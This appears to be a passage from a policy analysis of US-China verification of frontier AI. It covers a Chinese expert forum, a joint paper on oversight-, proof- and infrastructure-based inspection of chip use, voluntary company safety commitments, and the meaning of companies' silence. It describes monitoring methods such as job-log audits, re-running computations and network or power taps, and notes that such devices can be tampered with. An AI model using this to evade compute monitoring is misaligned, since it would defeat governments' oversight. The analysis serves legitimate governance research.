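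Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI development. He recommended civil aviation as a model because its strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and he called for mandatory incident reporting. He also wanted China and the United States to agree on definitions so that their incident channel could start working.

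Aviation is a more demanding model than it may sound, because it includes foreign inspection. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how governments supervise their airlines, and American officials certify and inspect repair shops in China. In 2022 American investigators travelled to China after a Boeing 737 flown by state-owned China Eastern crashed. Their access did not guarantee that the findings would become public. Three years later, the Chinese authorities had still not published a final report.

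The panellists advise the government but do not speak for it. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the forum covered the opening speeches and did not mention the argument about slowing down. The panellists' remarks are good evidence of what well-connected Chinese experts can say in public, including support for cooperation with Washington on safety.

### A joint paper on verification

Eight days before the forum, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on the question that the officials avoided. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could allow more cooperation, because each country could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. The researchers include the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Wang Dong, an international relations scholar at Peking University. The paper was published by the Safe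 AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together.

Inspecting AI begins with turning broad goals into claims that someone could check. "We are developing AI responsibly" is too vague to check, but "these chips only answer users' questions and do not train models" is specific enough. The chip example resembles one in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment.

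Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The claim about the chips can illustrate how such approaches might differ in practice:

- With oversight, inspectors or auditors would read the job logs and question the staff.
- With proof, the operator would produce technical evidence, for instance by re-running a sample of the work.
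- With infrastructure, equipment in the data centre would provide the evidence, such as devices that monitor network traffic or power use.

The categories overlap. For example, Amodo is building a pilot system that both re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and taps the network cables. A country that disliked foreign visitors might prefer proofs and devices, though people would still have to install the devices and check them for tampering. China's worries about American chips that report on their users would apply to these devices too.

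The paper draws on past cooperation to set out what US-China verification could and could not do. In the 1990s, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and they demonstrated the methods in Beijing in 1998. The programme ended after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs. Rivals with serious secrets were thus able to cooperate on technical work, but their cooperation did not survive a dispute about spying.

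Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Amodo is more confident about timing, but it has a commercial interest in the technology. Better evidence may come from a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

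The paper does not commit either government to anything, but scholars at Chinese universities would be unlikely to put their names to it if Beijing had forbidden the subject. Their participation suggests that verification is open for discussion in China, at least among scholars, even while officials reject a slowdown.

### What companies have promised

Chinese and American companies have signed several sets of voluntary safety commitments. The table compares the three with the most relevance to outside access.

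| Commitments | Chinese signatories | American signatories | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | None | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | Independent experts help test models before release |
| Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Zhipu AI, later MiniMax and 01.AI | The same six, xAI and others | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders take part |
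| Chinese industry alliance, December 2024 | 17 at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek | None | Companies disclose their safety practices |

None of them gives a foreign inspector the right to enter a data centre. The Seoul text comes closest, since it mentions independent evaluators and the companies' home governments, but it lets each company decide what is appropriate. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek did not sign it. They signed the domestic commitments instead, promising to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and protect their data and infrastructure. The body that organised those commitments has close ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the companies probably also signed to please a regulator.

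The easiest commitment to check is the Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Most of the large American companies published one by then or soon afterwards. None of the three Chinese signatories met the deadline. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which had not signed, published a detailed framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. There is less public evidence about the domestic commitments, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

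Publishing a framework is a modest step, since a company can do it without admitting inspectors. The September 2026 accord with the White House goes further because it includes a promise of outside auditors, but the companies choose them.

In 2024 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic also let a foreign government body, Britain's AI Safety Institute, test certain models before release. This is weak evidence about whether American companies would accept Chinese inspectors, because Britain is a close ally, the companies took part voluntarily, and testers who query a model learn much less than inspectors who read its code. However, no large Chinese developer is known to have given a foreign government similar access.

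Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do expose their models to outside examination by releasing the weights. This allowed the US government to publish its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without the company's help. Foreign governments can therefore examine how a released DeepSeek model behaves more freely than they can examine Anthropic's models. But the weights don't show where DeepSeek's chips are or what it is training now.

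The clearest company statement about verification is the July 2026 appeal, endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, that asked the US government to support work on pacing tools. Amodo writes that leading figures from all the major developers took part, but names none of them. Supporting research on such tools commits the two companies to less than agreeing to be inspected with them would. They might also benefit if the tools let them slow down without losing ground to rivals. Their support makes it harder for them to argue later that verification is pointless, but it does not show whether they would let Chinese officials read their code.

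### How to read the companies' silence

Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and the state telecoms groups have made no prominent public statement for or against foreign AI inspectors. Chinese AI executives do talk openly about their technical ambitions. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

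This silence is weaker evidence of opposition when a company cannot speak freely. Suppose a company has a 50 percent chance of favouring inspection and would say nothing if it opposed it. If a supporter would speak up 60 percent of the time, silence lowers the chance that the company is a supporter to 29 percent. If a supporter would speak up only 5 percent of the time, because it feared contradicting its government, silence lowers the chance only to 49 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but Chinese companies are probably much closer to the second case, because an executive who welcomed foreign inspectors before Beijing had taken a position would risk a lot for very little gain.

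Openly opposing inspection would also be risky for Chinese companies if Beijing later signed an agreement, so their silence does not mean they are content with it. American companies are freer to speak, so their silence is more informative. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, have said little about foreign inspectors in their data centres. But governments have not yet made a formal proposal, and companies have little reason to object publicly to a plan that may never affect them.

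A confidential survey could avoid some of these problems, but no published survey or interview study appears to ask Chinese AI companies about treaty inspection. Researchers would have to protect respondents and ask separately about chip counts, records audits and access to code. They would also have to interview the engineers and data-centre managers whom inspectors would depend on, not only executives.
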